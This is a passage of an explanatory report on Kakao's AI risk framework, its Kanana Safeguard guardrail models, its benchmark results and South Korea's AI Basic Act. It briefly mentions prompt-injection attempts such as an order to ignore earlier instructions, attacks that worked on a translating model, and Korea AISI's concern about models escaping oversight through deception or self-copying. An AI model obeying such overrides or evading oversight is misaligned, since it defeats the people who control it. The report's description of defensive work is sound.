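# Kakao's AI Safety Initiative and South Korean AI Governance

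## What Kakao's AI Safety Initiative is and how it works

The Kakao AI Safety Initiative (Kakao ASI) is the internal framework that Kakao, the South Korean company behind the messenger KakaoTalk, uses to manage the risks of the artificial intelligence it builds and runs. "ASI" here does not mean artificial superintelligence, its common meaning elsewhere. Kakao announced the framework on 23 October 2024 and presented it as a set of guidelines for the whole life of an AI system, from design and testing to monitoring and updates, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI*. South Korea had no general AI law until parliament passed the AI Basic Act two months after the launch. The act took effect on 22 January 2026 and imposes legal duties in some of the areas that Kakao's own rules cover.

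### Kakao and its AI rules since 2018

Nearly everyone in South Korea uses KakaoTalk, Kakao's messaging app. In its environmental, social and governance report for 2024, Kakao (2025) counted 48.95 million monthly users in the country and revenue of 7.87 trillion won for the year. Other companies in the Kakao group run services including a bank, a payment service, a taxi app, games and a music platform. The group had 94 affiliates at the end of 2025, down from 147 in May 2023, according to *Kakao Publishes Sustainability Report* (Lee, 2026). Kakao also develops language models called Kanana, some of which anyone can download.

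Kakao's written rules on algorithms are older than those models. Most of the company dates below come from *2024 카카오 그룹 기술윤리 보고서* (2024), the group's yearly report on technology ethics.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | Kakao publishes an algorithm ethics charter, the first from a South Korean company. It adds clauses in 2019, 2020 and 2022. |
| July 2022 | Kakao and its main affiliates form a joint technology ethics committee. |
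| March 2023 | The group adopts nine principles, its Guidelines for Responsible AI. |
| November 2023 | A 63-question tool for checking AI projects against the principles follows. |
| April 2024 | Kakao creates its AI Safety team. The ethics committee becomes the Group Technology Ethics Subcommittee. |
| May 2024 | Kakao and 13 other companies announce the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a voluntary promise on responsible AI. |
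| September 2024 | The group introduces its core checklist for AI services. |
| October 2024 | Kakao announces Kakao ASI. |
| November 2024 | The state opens the Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI). Kakao presents a tenth principle, user autonomy, at a UN forum. |
| December 2024 | Parliament passes the AI Basic Act. |
| May 2025 | Kakao releases the Kanana Safeguard guardrail models. |
| January 2026 | The AI Basic Act enters into force. |

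### The principles

Kakao ASI consists of ethics principles, a repeated cycle of risk management, and a chain of people who must approve a release. The principles predate the framework, as Kakao took them from the group guidelines of March 2023. Kakao's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework*, an English account of the system, lists ten. Social ethics is at the top as a universal principle, with inclusiveness and human rights on the level below. The remaining seven, which are meant to be closer to practice, cover non-discrimination, transparency, security, privacy, user protection, unintended side effects and user autonomy.

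Most of these are broad, and few companies would object to any of them. Only transparency has a visible limit. Kakao promises to tell users what the AI in a service is for and what risks it carries, but only to the extent that the explanation does not damage its competitiveness. Kakao's *AI Ethics*, the text of the older algorithm charter, contains the same reservation.

Kakao added the user autonomy clause last, in late 2024 (its technology ethics report gives October in one place and November in another). The clause commits the company to try to prevent people from depending on AI so heavily that they lose autonomy or endanger their physical, mental or social safety. Kakao said it added the clause because there had been cases in which imperfect technology and users' over-reliance on it had together put human life at risk. It settled the wording in consultation with the Korean Society of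 AI Ethics. Byun Soon-yong, an ethics professor who helped, described the clause in a press release from Kakao (2024) as a response to overdependence and obsession in AI services.

### How Kakao sorts and rates risks

Kakao identifies, assesses and responds to risks in a cycle that repeats for as long as the AI system is in use. It sorts risks by their source, classifying those that come from the AI itself as technical and those that come from people as ethical.

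Kakao further divides technical risks into the short-term limits of a model, such as incomplete or wrong answers, and "model autonomy", the longer-term risk that a system behaves unpredictably as it becomes more advanced. It divides ethical risks into malicious use and negligence, so carelessness counts even when nobody intends harm.

Kakao justifies this scheme by arguing that knowing the character of a risk makes it quicker to set priorities and prepare a response. That seems right for the easy cases, since a model that gets facts wrong needs different treatment from a user who wants to commit fraud. But many harms have two sources. When someone tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, the person is malicious and the model is too easy to trick. Over-reliance, which led Kakao to add its tenth principle, fits the scheme even less well, because "negligence" doesn't aptly describe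 a lonely user who talks to a chatbot all night. Kakao does not explain in its public accounts how it classifies such cases.

Kakao assesses a system using safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items, and red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to expose its faults. The system then gets a rating of low, moderate or high. If the rating is high, the developers must retrain the model or add controls, and AI Safety assesses it again. Kakao releases the model only once the rating is moderate or low.

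This is the firmest rule in the framework, but how strict it is depends on what counts as high. Kakao gives no criteria for the three ratings in its accounts of the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what qualifies.

### One model on its way to release

When Kakao wants to put a new language model into a service, the AI Safety team runs the risk cycle on it and shares the results with the Enterprise Risk Management (ERM) Committee. The committee has existed since December 2022, meets monthly and reports directly to the chief executive. It handles all kinds of risk across the company, including AI. Its members review the assessment, agree on it, and decide which points need a decision from top management. Management then gives or refuses final approval, and Kakao names the chief executive as the person who approves the release.

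The board of directors is not part of this chain. Its ESG committee received training on the AI risk framework in December 2024, but Kakao does not describe directors having a vote or veto.

Kakao created its AI Safety unit in April 2024 with two task forces, AI Guardians and AI Guardrail. AI Guardians brings together staff from privacy, legal affairs, security, external affairs and public relations to review planned services for problems. It continues the work of a policy support group from 2023. AI Guardrail builds filters for Kakao's AI products.

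At the end of 2024 the whole team belonged to Kanana X, the unit in charge of Kakao's AI services, according to Kakao's organisation chart. The people who rated a model therefore worked for the unit with the most interest in launching it. The head of Kanana X, Lee Sang-ho, also chaired the group's Technology Ethics Subcommittee. The ERM Committee was the first checkpoint outside the unit, and Kakao has not disclosed whether the committee has ever sent a model back. None of this shows that anyone softened a rating.

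Services go through a similar review. A team with a generative AI service, even one only for employees, applies to AI Safety and explains the service in a meeting. The team then receives an opinion and test results and makes changes, over several rounds if necessary. The process can end there for an internal tool. A public service also needs a completed "Checklist for Safe AI", approval from the ERM Committee and confirmation from senior executives.

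### The group's core checklist

The "Core Checklist for Safe AI" belongs to the Kakao group and is not part of Kakao ASI, although the two are connected at this point. It applies to the companies in the Technology Ethics Subcommittee. In 2024 there were ten, including Kakao's bank, payment and taxi companies.

It began as an attempt to make the nine principles of 2023 usable. A task force of planners, developers and service staff wrote 63 questions, arranged them by stage of development and tied each to a principle, so that a team working through the list would check its project and its compliance with the principles together. After a pilot inside the company, the subcommittee reworked the tool into something every affiliate could apply, and agreed the result in June 2024. The core checklist keeps seven items that the group considered basic, bias and transparency among them. It has four stages:

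- planning and design
- data collection and processing
- model development, or planning and implementation
- operation and monitoring

Before an affiliate launches or updates an AI service, its technology or AI lead fills in the form. The legal department reviews it, the affiliate's chief executive signs it, and the company files it with the subcommittee, which keeps it on record. Kakao concedes that a completed form cannot guarantee every risk has been caught.

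The checklist is a self-assessment. Kakao does not mention the subcommittee running any tests or having a procedure for rejecting a form. The signature does put a named executive's approval on file before the launch, which could matter a good deal if something goes wrong later.

Some affiliates go further on their own. KakaoBank rates each AI model as high, medium or low risk. Medium- and high-risk models must meet requirements at every stage of their life cycle, and high-risk models also need approval from the bank's chief AI governance officer. The bank adopted this policy in September 2023, a year before Kakao ASI.

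By November 2025, the checklist cited a National Human Rights Commission of Korea tool for assessing AI's effects on human rights as a main reference, according to Kakao (2025). A separate checklist on protecting children and teenagers followed the same year. In the summer of 2026, the subcommittee, by then called the AI & Technology Ethics Subcommittee and led by a new chair, gained an advisory panel of seven outside experts. Its members include Byun Soon-yong and the director of Korea AISI. Lee (2026) reported in *Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics* that Kakao gave the AI Basic Act as one reason for the panel. Kakao has promised to reflect the panel's recommendations in internal policy and to make the panel's activities public.

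### Kanana Safeguard

The most tangible product of Kakao's safety work is a set of guardrail models, which screen user messages or another model's answers for harmful content. In May 2025 Kakao (2025) released three of them under the name Kanana Safeguard, with a licence that permits commercial use and modification. It reported that they outperformed leading global models on Korean-language safety tasks, but gave no scores in the announcement.

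The engineers explain their choices in Kakao's *AI's self-protection system*. They built three models because the risks differ in kind and call for different information:

- Kanana Safeguard reads the user's message and, where there is one, the AI's reply. It looks for hate, bullying, sexual content, crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and misinformation. A question about how to steal from a friend is unsafe on its own, but the exchange counts as safe if the AI refuses.
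- Kanana Safeguard-Siren reads only the user's message and flags legal or policy problems, such as requests for personal data or for expert advice. Kakao's example is a user who asks whether soju, a Korean spirit, will disinfect a cut hand.
- Kanana Safeguard-Prompt looks for attempts to manipulate the model, such as an order to ignore its earlier instructions.

Checking every question and every answer with a large model requires three model runs instead of one, which costs more and makes users wait longer. Kakao therefore used smaller models, with 8 billion parameters for difficult judgements and 2.1 billion for simpler ones, and had them return each verdict as a single token. Korean examples of attacks on chatbots were also scarce, and when the engineers asked a language model to translate foreign ones, the attacks worked on that model. The engineers used conventional machine translation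 instead and had experts write some of the missing types of attack by hand.

Filters of this sort block some harmless messages and miss some harmful ones. At launch, Kakao decided that blocking ordinary users was the worse error for the Prompt model, and accepted that more attacks would get through because another model in the series would check the answers. A developer who uses the Prompt model alone gets the lenient filter without that second check. Kakao also acknowledges that a "safe" verdict means only that a text falls outside the listed categories, so risks not on the list go undetected.

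In November 2025, Kakao reported that its major AI services were using Kanana Safeguard. Within Kakao ASI, a filter like this is presumably one of the added controls that can lower a system's risk from high to moderate.

### The Kanana-2 safety evaluation

In August 2026, Kakao published safety test results for two small versions of its Kanana-2 model, with 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters, which it had released on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 28 July. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation* reports that Kakao ran the evaluation itself, on its own platform, using a Korean-language benchmark called AssurAI. The benchmark has 9,560 items in 35 risk categories (Kakao had put the dataset at 11,480 entries the previous November). Kakao regrouped the categories into five: social risk, sexual content and child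 protection, crime, violence, and infringement of rights. An AI model graded the answers against fixed criteria, with higher scores being better. Kakao compared its models with Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen in similar sizes.

| Kanana-2 version | Kanana-2 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The lead over Qwen is clear, but the lead over Gemma at the smaller size is only 0.02 points, too little to interpret without error margins. Kakao also helped develop the benchmark in a government project with the university KAIST and an industry standards association. A Korean test suits models with Korean users, but Kakao, as a Korean developer that co-wrote the test, has an obvious advantage over Google and Alibaba.

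The more important gap for Kakao ASI is that Kakao did not translate its reported score of 0.70 into low, moderate or high, so it is unclear how the models fared under the company's own release rule. All five groups also concern harmful content. None corresponds to model autonomy, the long-term technical risk in Kakao's scheme, although the company intends to extend its evaluations to AI agents.

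The results came out three weeks after the models, though the tests may well have come first, since Kakao's head of AI safety, Kim Kyung-hoon, described the work as checking the models in advance. But Kakao also called the exercise a starting point for expanding routine pre-release assessments to all the in-house models it makes public. Under the October 2024 framework, one would have expected every model to be undergoing such an assessment already.

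### What remains unpublished

Kakao does not appear to have revised the framework since 2024, though the evidence is limited. AI Safety is responsible for updating it when new risks appear. Digital Today (2025), reporting on the group's 2025 technology ethics report, mentioned the children's checklist and staff training but no new version of Kakao ASI. Lee's article on the 2025 sustainability report highlighted Kanana Safeguard under AI safety and also mentioned no revision. News summaries could easily omit a revision.

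Kakao has published fairly detailed descriptions of the procedure but almost nothing about its results. The descriptions include the three ratings and the release rule, but no scoring scale, no completed assessment of a named model, and no count of systems that AI Safety rated high or that management turned down. The rule covers only release, and Kakao names no level of risk at which it would stop training a model or withdraw one already in use.

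## Voluntary promises and cooperation with the government

In 2024, Kakao wrote the rules of Kakao ASI for itself, signed a public pledge at an international summit, joined a cooperation agreement with a new state institute, and had staff on several government committees. Kakao's technology ethics report lists the pledge and the agreement together as partnerships, but they commit the company to quite different things, and a committee seat commits it to less than either.

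| Tie | What Kakao owes | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge (Seoul AI Business Pledge, May 2024) | Internal rules for managing AI risk, among other promises | Anyone can compare the pledge with what Kakao publishes, but no body has that task |
| Cooperation agreement (Korea AISI's consortium, November 2024) | Joint research and exchange of knowledge | The partners in the agreement |
| Seat on an advisory body | Advice to a ministry, nothing about Kakao's own products | The ministry that runs the body |

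None of these ties lets anyone outside Kakao stop the release of a model.

### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, half a year after the first AI safety summit in Britain. The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusion as goals. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of government AI safety institutes, and companies signed two separate texts, one on each day.

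Kakao signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge of 22 May along with 13 other companies, including Naver, Samsung Electronics, Google and OpenAI. Lee Jong-ho, then science minister, called it "a voluntary commitment", according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*. Cisco joined the pledge in August.

Much of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) concerns other matters, such as investment in new models, help for start-ups, training, and services for vulnerable groups. One clause deals with internal governance. It commits the companies to adopt policies under which they

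- identify and evaluate vulnerabilities and risks
- feed the results of their own evaluations into the life cycle of the model, and consider outside evaluations, such as those of a state AI safety institute, "where appropriate"
- monitor AI safety incidents and respond to them.

The pledge sets no deadline, does not define what level of risk is too high, and does not require companies to report on their progress. Each company decides for itself when an outside evaluation is appropriate.

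Kakao ASI, announced five months later, covers the first item almost exactly with its risk cycle. It covers half of the second, since a model with a high rating goes back to its developers, but Kakao's approval chain does not include an outside evaluator. The match is weakest on incidents. The framework includes monitoring, but in its accounts of the framework, Kakao does not explain what happens after something goes wrong or whom it would inform.

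Kakao describes the pledge and the framework a page apart in its technology ethics report, but does not say that the pledge led to the framework or otherwise connect them. The closest the report comes to giving a motive is a statement by Kim Kyung-hoon, the head of AI safety, that Kakao expected the spread of AI to increase its effects on society.

Much of the framework also predated the pledge, since the principles, the ERM Committee and the AI Safety unit all existed before the summit. In April 2024, Kakao had also become the first Korean member of the AI Alliance, a network led by IBM and Meta, and joined its work on trust and safety. Large companies usually manage risks by identifying, assessing and responding to them in that order, so the two texts would probably look alike even if nobody at Kakao had consulted the pledge. The summit may have sped up the work, but there is no public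 evidence that it did.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments and Naver's framework

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May are stricter and have a different list of signatories. *Big tech pledges to undertake some AI Seoul-searching* (Wood, 2024) explains that the companies promised to publish safety frameworks showing how they measure the risks of their models. The frameworks must also cover severe risks that would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below that threshold.

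Sixteen companies made this promise at the summit. Naver and Samsung Electronics signed both texts, but Kakao signed only the pledge. More companies have since been added to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which was last updated in February 2025. Kakao's account of its partnerships in 2024 includes the pledge but not the Commitments.

Kakao breaks no promise by leaving the Commitments' thresholds out of Kakao ASI. The pledge's signatories "recognize" the Commitments and say they will work in line with them, which could be read as tying Kakao to the stricter text indirectly. But they say the same of a United Nations resolution and an international code of conduct, and recognising a document is far from adopting its thresholds.

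Naver, which runs South Korea's largest search engine, published its framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the summit. The two dangers covered in NAVER (2024) are loss of control, defined as AI systems severely disempowering the human species, and misuse, with biochemical weapons as the main example.

To address the risk of loss of control, Naver aims to evaluate its frontier systems every three months, or sooner if their performance grows sixfold. Frontier systems are the most capable ones that exist now or will exist within a few years. Because performance is hard to express as a single number, Naver can use the amount of computing that went into training as an indicator.

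For misuse, the decision depends on what the system is for and how much it needs safety guardrails:

| Purpose | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until further safety measures are in place |
| Special | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

The final decision belongs to Naver's board or its risk management committee, whereas Kakao's chain ends with the chief executive.

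This is more definite than anything Kakao has published, but it is still imprecise. The sixfold figure only triggers an evaluation, and Naver does not say what finding about loss of control would make it stop. Nor does it define a "high" need for guardrails, just as Kakao does not define "high" risk. The Commitments include not developing a model, whereas Naver's rules only provide for withholding deployment. Kakao could also fairly argue that thresholds for catastrophe matter little for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. But unlike Naver, it has not set a date for its next evaluation or stated in writing when it would withhold a model.

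### Korea AISI and its consortium

The South Korean government opened the Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. It is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded research body, and Kim Myung-joo has directed it since it opened. The safety institute does research and cannot fine companies or ban products.

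Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* lists the institute's tasks as identifying risks that need to be managed at the national level, developing methods for evaluating them, testing models, and building the necessary datasets and tools. Its examples of such risks are models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight through deception or by copying themselves. The institute also advises companies, according to its *AI Safety Policy*.

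At the institute's opening, Kim promised to help Korean AI companies reduce risks that hold back their global competitiveness, according to Asia Economy's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens*. Part of the institute's role is thus to help the companies whose models it examines.

On the same day, 24 companies, universities and research organisations, including Kakao, signed a memorandum of understanding as the Republic of Korea AI Safety Consortium. The members agreed to work with the institute on safety frameworks, policy research on international rules, and technical questions. The published descriptions of the agreement do not mention any duty to submit a model for testing or to act on the results. In 2026 the institute also signed a separate agreement with the US company OpenAI on sharing methods for evaluating high-risk uses, according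 to Digital Today.

### What the cooperation has produced

In January 2025, Kim said the institute would begin building an "AI risk management system" that year with LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao. He described it in Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director* as a tool for detecting and reducing dangers that the companies do not fully understand.

Among the institute's later projects, the closest match is its AI Risk Map, which sorts risks by their cause, the stage at which they arise and who is involved. The map can record a model's weakness and a user's intent separately, so it could suit harms that come from both, which fit Kakao's own scheme badly. IST's *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025), an article by an American think tank that had discussed the map with the institute, reported in December 2025 that it had not yet been released. A month later, the institute presented the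 approach to American officials and scientists at a workshop on weapons risks, described in Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026). Neither account credits Kakao or the consortium with a role in the map.

The consortium's contribution to a smaller project is clearer. In March 2026, the institute published a Korean edition of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, with added examples of Korean law and technology from consortium members, according to Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026). The 2026 report was already out in English.

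#### The evaluation of Kanana

The institute has also tested a Kakao model, Kanana Essence 1.5. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) published the results in December 2025, in its first safety evaluation of a Korean model. Kakao's model scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). The Seoul pledge asks companies to consider this sort of outside evaluation, which is better evidence than Kakao's own tests. The comparison favoured Kakao, though, because both rival models dated from mid-2024.

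Publishing the results was unusual. Kim had said in January 2025 that evaluation results would stay confidential, and the institute did not decide until June 2026 to release them gradually, according to *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026). By August 2026, it had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, all after their release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). MSIT named Kanana as its example of a published result. If the institute or the companies choose which results to publish, the public is likely to see the favorable ones first.

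South Korea has no legal or institutional channel for the government to receive a model before launch. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI take part in government evaluations before release. In August 2026, the White House discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with the most sensitive closed models and exempting models whose weights anyone can download. Such a rule would not cover Kakao's open Kanana models.

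#### AssurAI

Kakao's most substantial contribution to shared safety work is AssurAI, the benchmark it later used on Kanana-2. KAIST and the Telecommunications Technology Association built it with two other universities, the data company Selectstar and Kakao (Lim, Han and colleagues, *AssurAI*, 2025). Kim Kyung-hoon is one of the paper's three co-authors from Kakao.

Experts took the 35 risk factors from two existing lists, choosing those that were relevant to Korea and practical to build data for. They wrote a tenth of the items by hand as examples for the rest. Selectstar then produced most of the items through crowdsourcing, three people labelled each item independently, and a team of specialists checked for faults. The text portion is the same size as the set Kakao used to test Kanana-2. The remaining sixth of the dataset is images, video and audio.

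In a trial on four open models, an AI judge scored their answers from 1 (risky) to 5 (safe). The average scores were 3.90 for LG's EXAONE 3.5, 3.87 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, 3.79 for Mistral and 3.30 for Llama 3.1. The differences among the top three were not statistically significant, so the dataset could be used to identify a clearly weaker model but not to rank the others.

Kakao's role was to pilot the data on commercial models and report the results to the team, which then revised the earlier stages. Lim and colleagues name GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the five models in the pilot but do not say whether a Kanana model was included. Kakao has less of an advantage as a co-developer of the test now that the team has put AssurAI online, where any developer can study it or train on it.

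The dataset covers over-reliance and loss of user autonomy, the concerns behind Kakao's tenth principle. It also includes content about weapons, but it has no category for models that evade human oversight, one of Korea AISI's examples of a national risk.

### Seats on government committees

Kakao documents these roles for 2024:

| Government body | Kakao's role |
|---|---|
| MSIT | Member of the AI ethics and trustworthiness forum, a committee on AI ethics impact assessment, the preparatory committee for Korea AISI and an advisory group on global AI norms |
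| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Participant in discussions on global AI governance and in a public-private meeting on economic security |
| Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism | Member of a working group on AI and copyright |
| Presidential Advisory Council on Science and Technology | Member of an expert committee on ICT convergence |

Kakao reports the seats but not what its representatives argued for. The AI Basic Act's Enforcement Decree, which fills in the details of the law, gave companies another chance to influence the rules. MSIT planned to release drafts for comment from companies and users by the end of June 2025 but missed the date, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Kakao may well have commented on the drafts or worked through an industry association, but this report has no record of its positions on the Act or the decree. At least one association,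 the Korea Software Industry Association, helps apply the law by running MSIT's help desk for companies with questions about the Act, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency.

The government has good reason to involve Kakao in AI policymaking, because it is one of the few organisations in South Korea that both train language models and run services for tens of millions of people. Officials drafting a rule on harmful content need to know how often a filter blocks innocent messages and how much it costs to run, which Kakao's engineers have had to find out for their own services.

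The same access lets a company shape rules before they bind it. Kakao says openly that its AI Safety team works with ministries to help develop national AI policy. It says the team, which also rates the company's models, talks to the press, civic groups and local governments to improve the public image of Kakao's AI.

Kakao's interests on a committee are not always obvious. On copyright, a developer of language models benefits from cheap access to text and music, but the Kakao group also sells web novels, webtoons and music, and those businesses benefit from strong protection. Kakao's position cannot be inferred from its committee seat without a record of what its representative said.

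Kakao's ties to Korea AISI are more of a concern. The company sat on the committee that prepared the institute's launch, and the institute later tested Kakao's Kanana model. In January 2025, the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, was working on criteria for the AI systems that the Act would regulate while planning joint work with Kakao and other developers. He now sits on Kakao's ethics advisory panel. There is no sign that the institute was lenient with Kanana, but its findings would be easier to trust if its director did not also advise the company.

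## What the AI Basic Act requires and which duties reach Kakao

The AI Basic Act applies to Kakao mainly through its transparency rules. Kakao must tell users when a service runs on generative AI and label what the AI produces. The Act also sets safety duties for the largest models, but Kanana models of the sizes discussed below are far too small for these to apply. The Act's duties for sensitive uses such as lending fall mostly on affiliates like KakaoBank.

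### From bill to law

South Korean lawmakers introduced a first general AI bill in 2021, but it stalled around the general election of April 2024. By November of that year, members of the new parliament had proposed about twenty bills, and a subcommittee merged them into one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Parliament passed the merged bill on 26 December 2024. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025 and gave companies a year to prepare.

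The Act left many details, including the compute threshold, to the Enforcement Decree. MSIT circulated a draft in September 2025 and announced in December that it would keep the draft largely unchanged. The president signed the Decree on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, and the Act and the Decree took effect the next day.

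Parliament had already amended the Act by then. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the amendment of 30 December 2025 mostly promotes the industry through public procurement, venture funding and research institutes, and its remaining parts were due to take effect on 21 July 2026.

### The duties, article by article

The Act regulates "AI business operators", which develop AI and provide it to others or build products or services on AI that another company developed. The article numbers below follow the English edition of the statute by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026).

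| Article | Which AI | What the operator must do | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Generative and high-impact | Tell users in advance that the product uses AI. For generative AI, also label the output. | Binding |
| 32 | High-performance | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the whole life cycle, monitor and respond to incidents, and send the results to MSIT. | Binding |
| 33 | All | Check before launch whether the AI is high-impact. | Binding, but asking MSIT to confirm the answer is optional |
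| 34 | High-impact | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, have people supervise the system, and keep records. | Binding |
| 35 | High-impact | Assess the effects on basic rights. | Effort only |

Under Article 35, operators "shall endeavor" to carry out the assessment. Government agencies must give priority to assessed products when they buy high-impact AI, which gives companies a commercial incentive to do it. A company that sells nothing to the state loses little by skipping it.

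Article 34 requires the operator to have a plan for explaining the main criteria behind a result and giving an overview of the training data, but only as far as the technology allows.

Article 31 has a stricter rule for sounds, images and video that people could mistake for reality. Users must be able to recognise clearly that an AI made them. For works of art, the operator may place the notice where it does not spoil the work, which could matter for the webtoons the Kakao group sells.

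### The test for high-performance AI

Article 32 applies only to AI that meets three conditions in the Enforcement Decree at once. BSA (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, listed them in comments to MSIT:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations in total to train it
- it uses the most advanced AI technology
- it could have a widespread and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights.

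Only the first condition is numerical. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to correct the model during training.

The 3-billion-parameter version of Kanana-2 would have needed about 5,600 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations (10^26 ÷ (6 × 3 × 10^9)). If Kakao had trained it on 15 trillion tokens, a very large amount for a model of its size, training would have used 2.7 × 10^23 operations, about 1/370 of the threshold.

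The largest model in Kakao's first Kanana family, Kanana Flag, has 32.5 billion parameters. It would have to be trained on about 510 trillion tokens to qualify. With the same 15 trillion tokens, it would fall short by a factor of 34. To reach the threshold, Kakao would have to train something like a trillion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens.

Kakao could in theory come under Article 32 by another route. In August 2026 MSIT was consulting on a notice that would explain how to comply with the article. Under the draft, fine-tuning and data preparation count towards total compute, and a company that brings a model into scope through a "substantial modification" takes on all the duties. So Kakao could become the responsible operator if it took a model just below 10^26 operations and trained it further. BSA objected that the draft does not define a substantial modification, and that such a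 company would have to assess risks from training it had no part in.

The draft also sets deadlines for reporting safety incidents. The operator would have to make a first report within 24 hours of learning of an incident. It would then have seven days from that report to describe its initial response, and 15 days to report the cause, the harm and how it would prevent a repeat.

According to The Asia Business Daily, MSIT's position in September 2025 was that no Korean or foreign model yet met the compute standard, though it expected some to do so. It would be surprising if the largest American models still fell short at the end of 2026. But a model over the threshold does not automatically qualify, because the other two conditions are matters of judgement.

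### The test for high-impact AI

Article 2 lists the fields in which AI can be high-impact, including health care, medical devices, energy, drinking water, transport, school assessment, and decisions that significantly affect a person's rights, "such as employment and loan assessments" (CSET translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025).

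An AI system in a listed field counts as high-impact only if its effect is also serious enough. Under MSIT's guideline, the operator judges this by considering how far the risk extends, how grave and frequent it is, what happens if the system fails, and how much people really intervene. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo explains this step in a column in 정 (2026), *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*. In Lee's example, an AI that corrects typing errors in job applications only helps the recruiter, while one that scores and ranks the applicants in effect decides who drops out.

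Lee warns companies against relying on the defence that a human makes the final decision. If staff simply copy the AI's ranking, a name on the approval form does little to show that the AI was unimportant. He also advises companies to record their reasons even when they conclude that a system is not high-impact, because otherwise they cannot prove they checked.

### Which duties reach which Kakao company

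The duties apply to the company that develops or offers the AI, so Kakao does not take on an affiliate's duties merely by owning shares in it.

| Case | Responsible operator | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Kanana assistant in KakaoTalk | Kakao | Notice and labels (31), advance check (33) |
| KakaoTalk service on OpenAI's model | Kakao for the service, OpenAI for the model | Notice and labels (31) and advance check (33) for Kakao. Safety duties (32), if the model qualifies, for OpenAI. |
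| AI loan screening at KakaoBank | KakaoBank, on the better reading | Notice (31), advance check (33), high-impact duties (34), effort at an impact assessment (35) |
| AI health service at Kakao Healthcare | Kakao Healthcare | Advance check (33). If high-impact, also notice (31), high-impact duties (34) and effort at an impact assessment (35). |

#### A Kanana assistant in KakaoTalk

Kakao develops the model and runs the service, so it cannot shift responsibility to another company. The advance notice should be easy to give, and it may not be necessary, because the September 2025 draft of the Decree waived it where the use of AI is obvious, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. Someone who opens an assistant to ask it a question presumably knows it is AI, but the use of AI is less obvious when a summary appears in an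 ordinary group chat.

Labels are harder in a messenger because people forward content. MSIT's guideline lets operators choose between a visible mark and an invisible one, such as machine-readable data in the file, but those who choose the invisible mark must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). A user who creates an image sees this notice, but a friend who receives the forwarded image may not.

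A general assistant is probably not high-impact under the Act, even if some users ask it about chest pain or debt, because Kakao does not offer it as a medical or lending service. But classification depends on where the AI is used, so Kakao would benefit from recording its reasons for treating the assistant as not high-impact.

#### A service built on OpenAI's model

Kakao and OpenAI brought ChatGPT into KakaoTalk in October 2025. OpenAI develops the model, and Kakao offers a service that uses it. The transparency duties apply to both kinds of operator, so Kakao cannot leave them to OpenAI. But an invisible mark is easiest to add inside the model, which Kakao does not control. Lee Keun-woo advises companies that buy AI to secure a contractual right to the developer's high-impact assessment and supporting documents.

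A bill that the lawmaker Ahn Cheol-soo introduced in July 2026 would require developers to add machine-readable marks and service companies to add visible ones. That would suit Kakao's position better than the present rule, under which either company may assume that the other has added the marks.

#### Loan screening at KakaoBank

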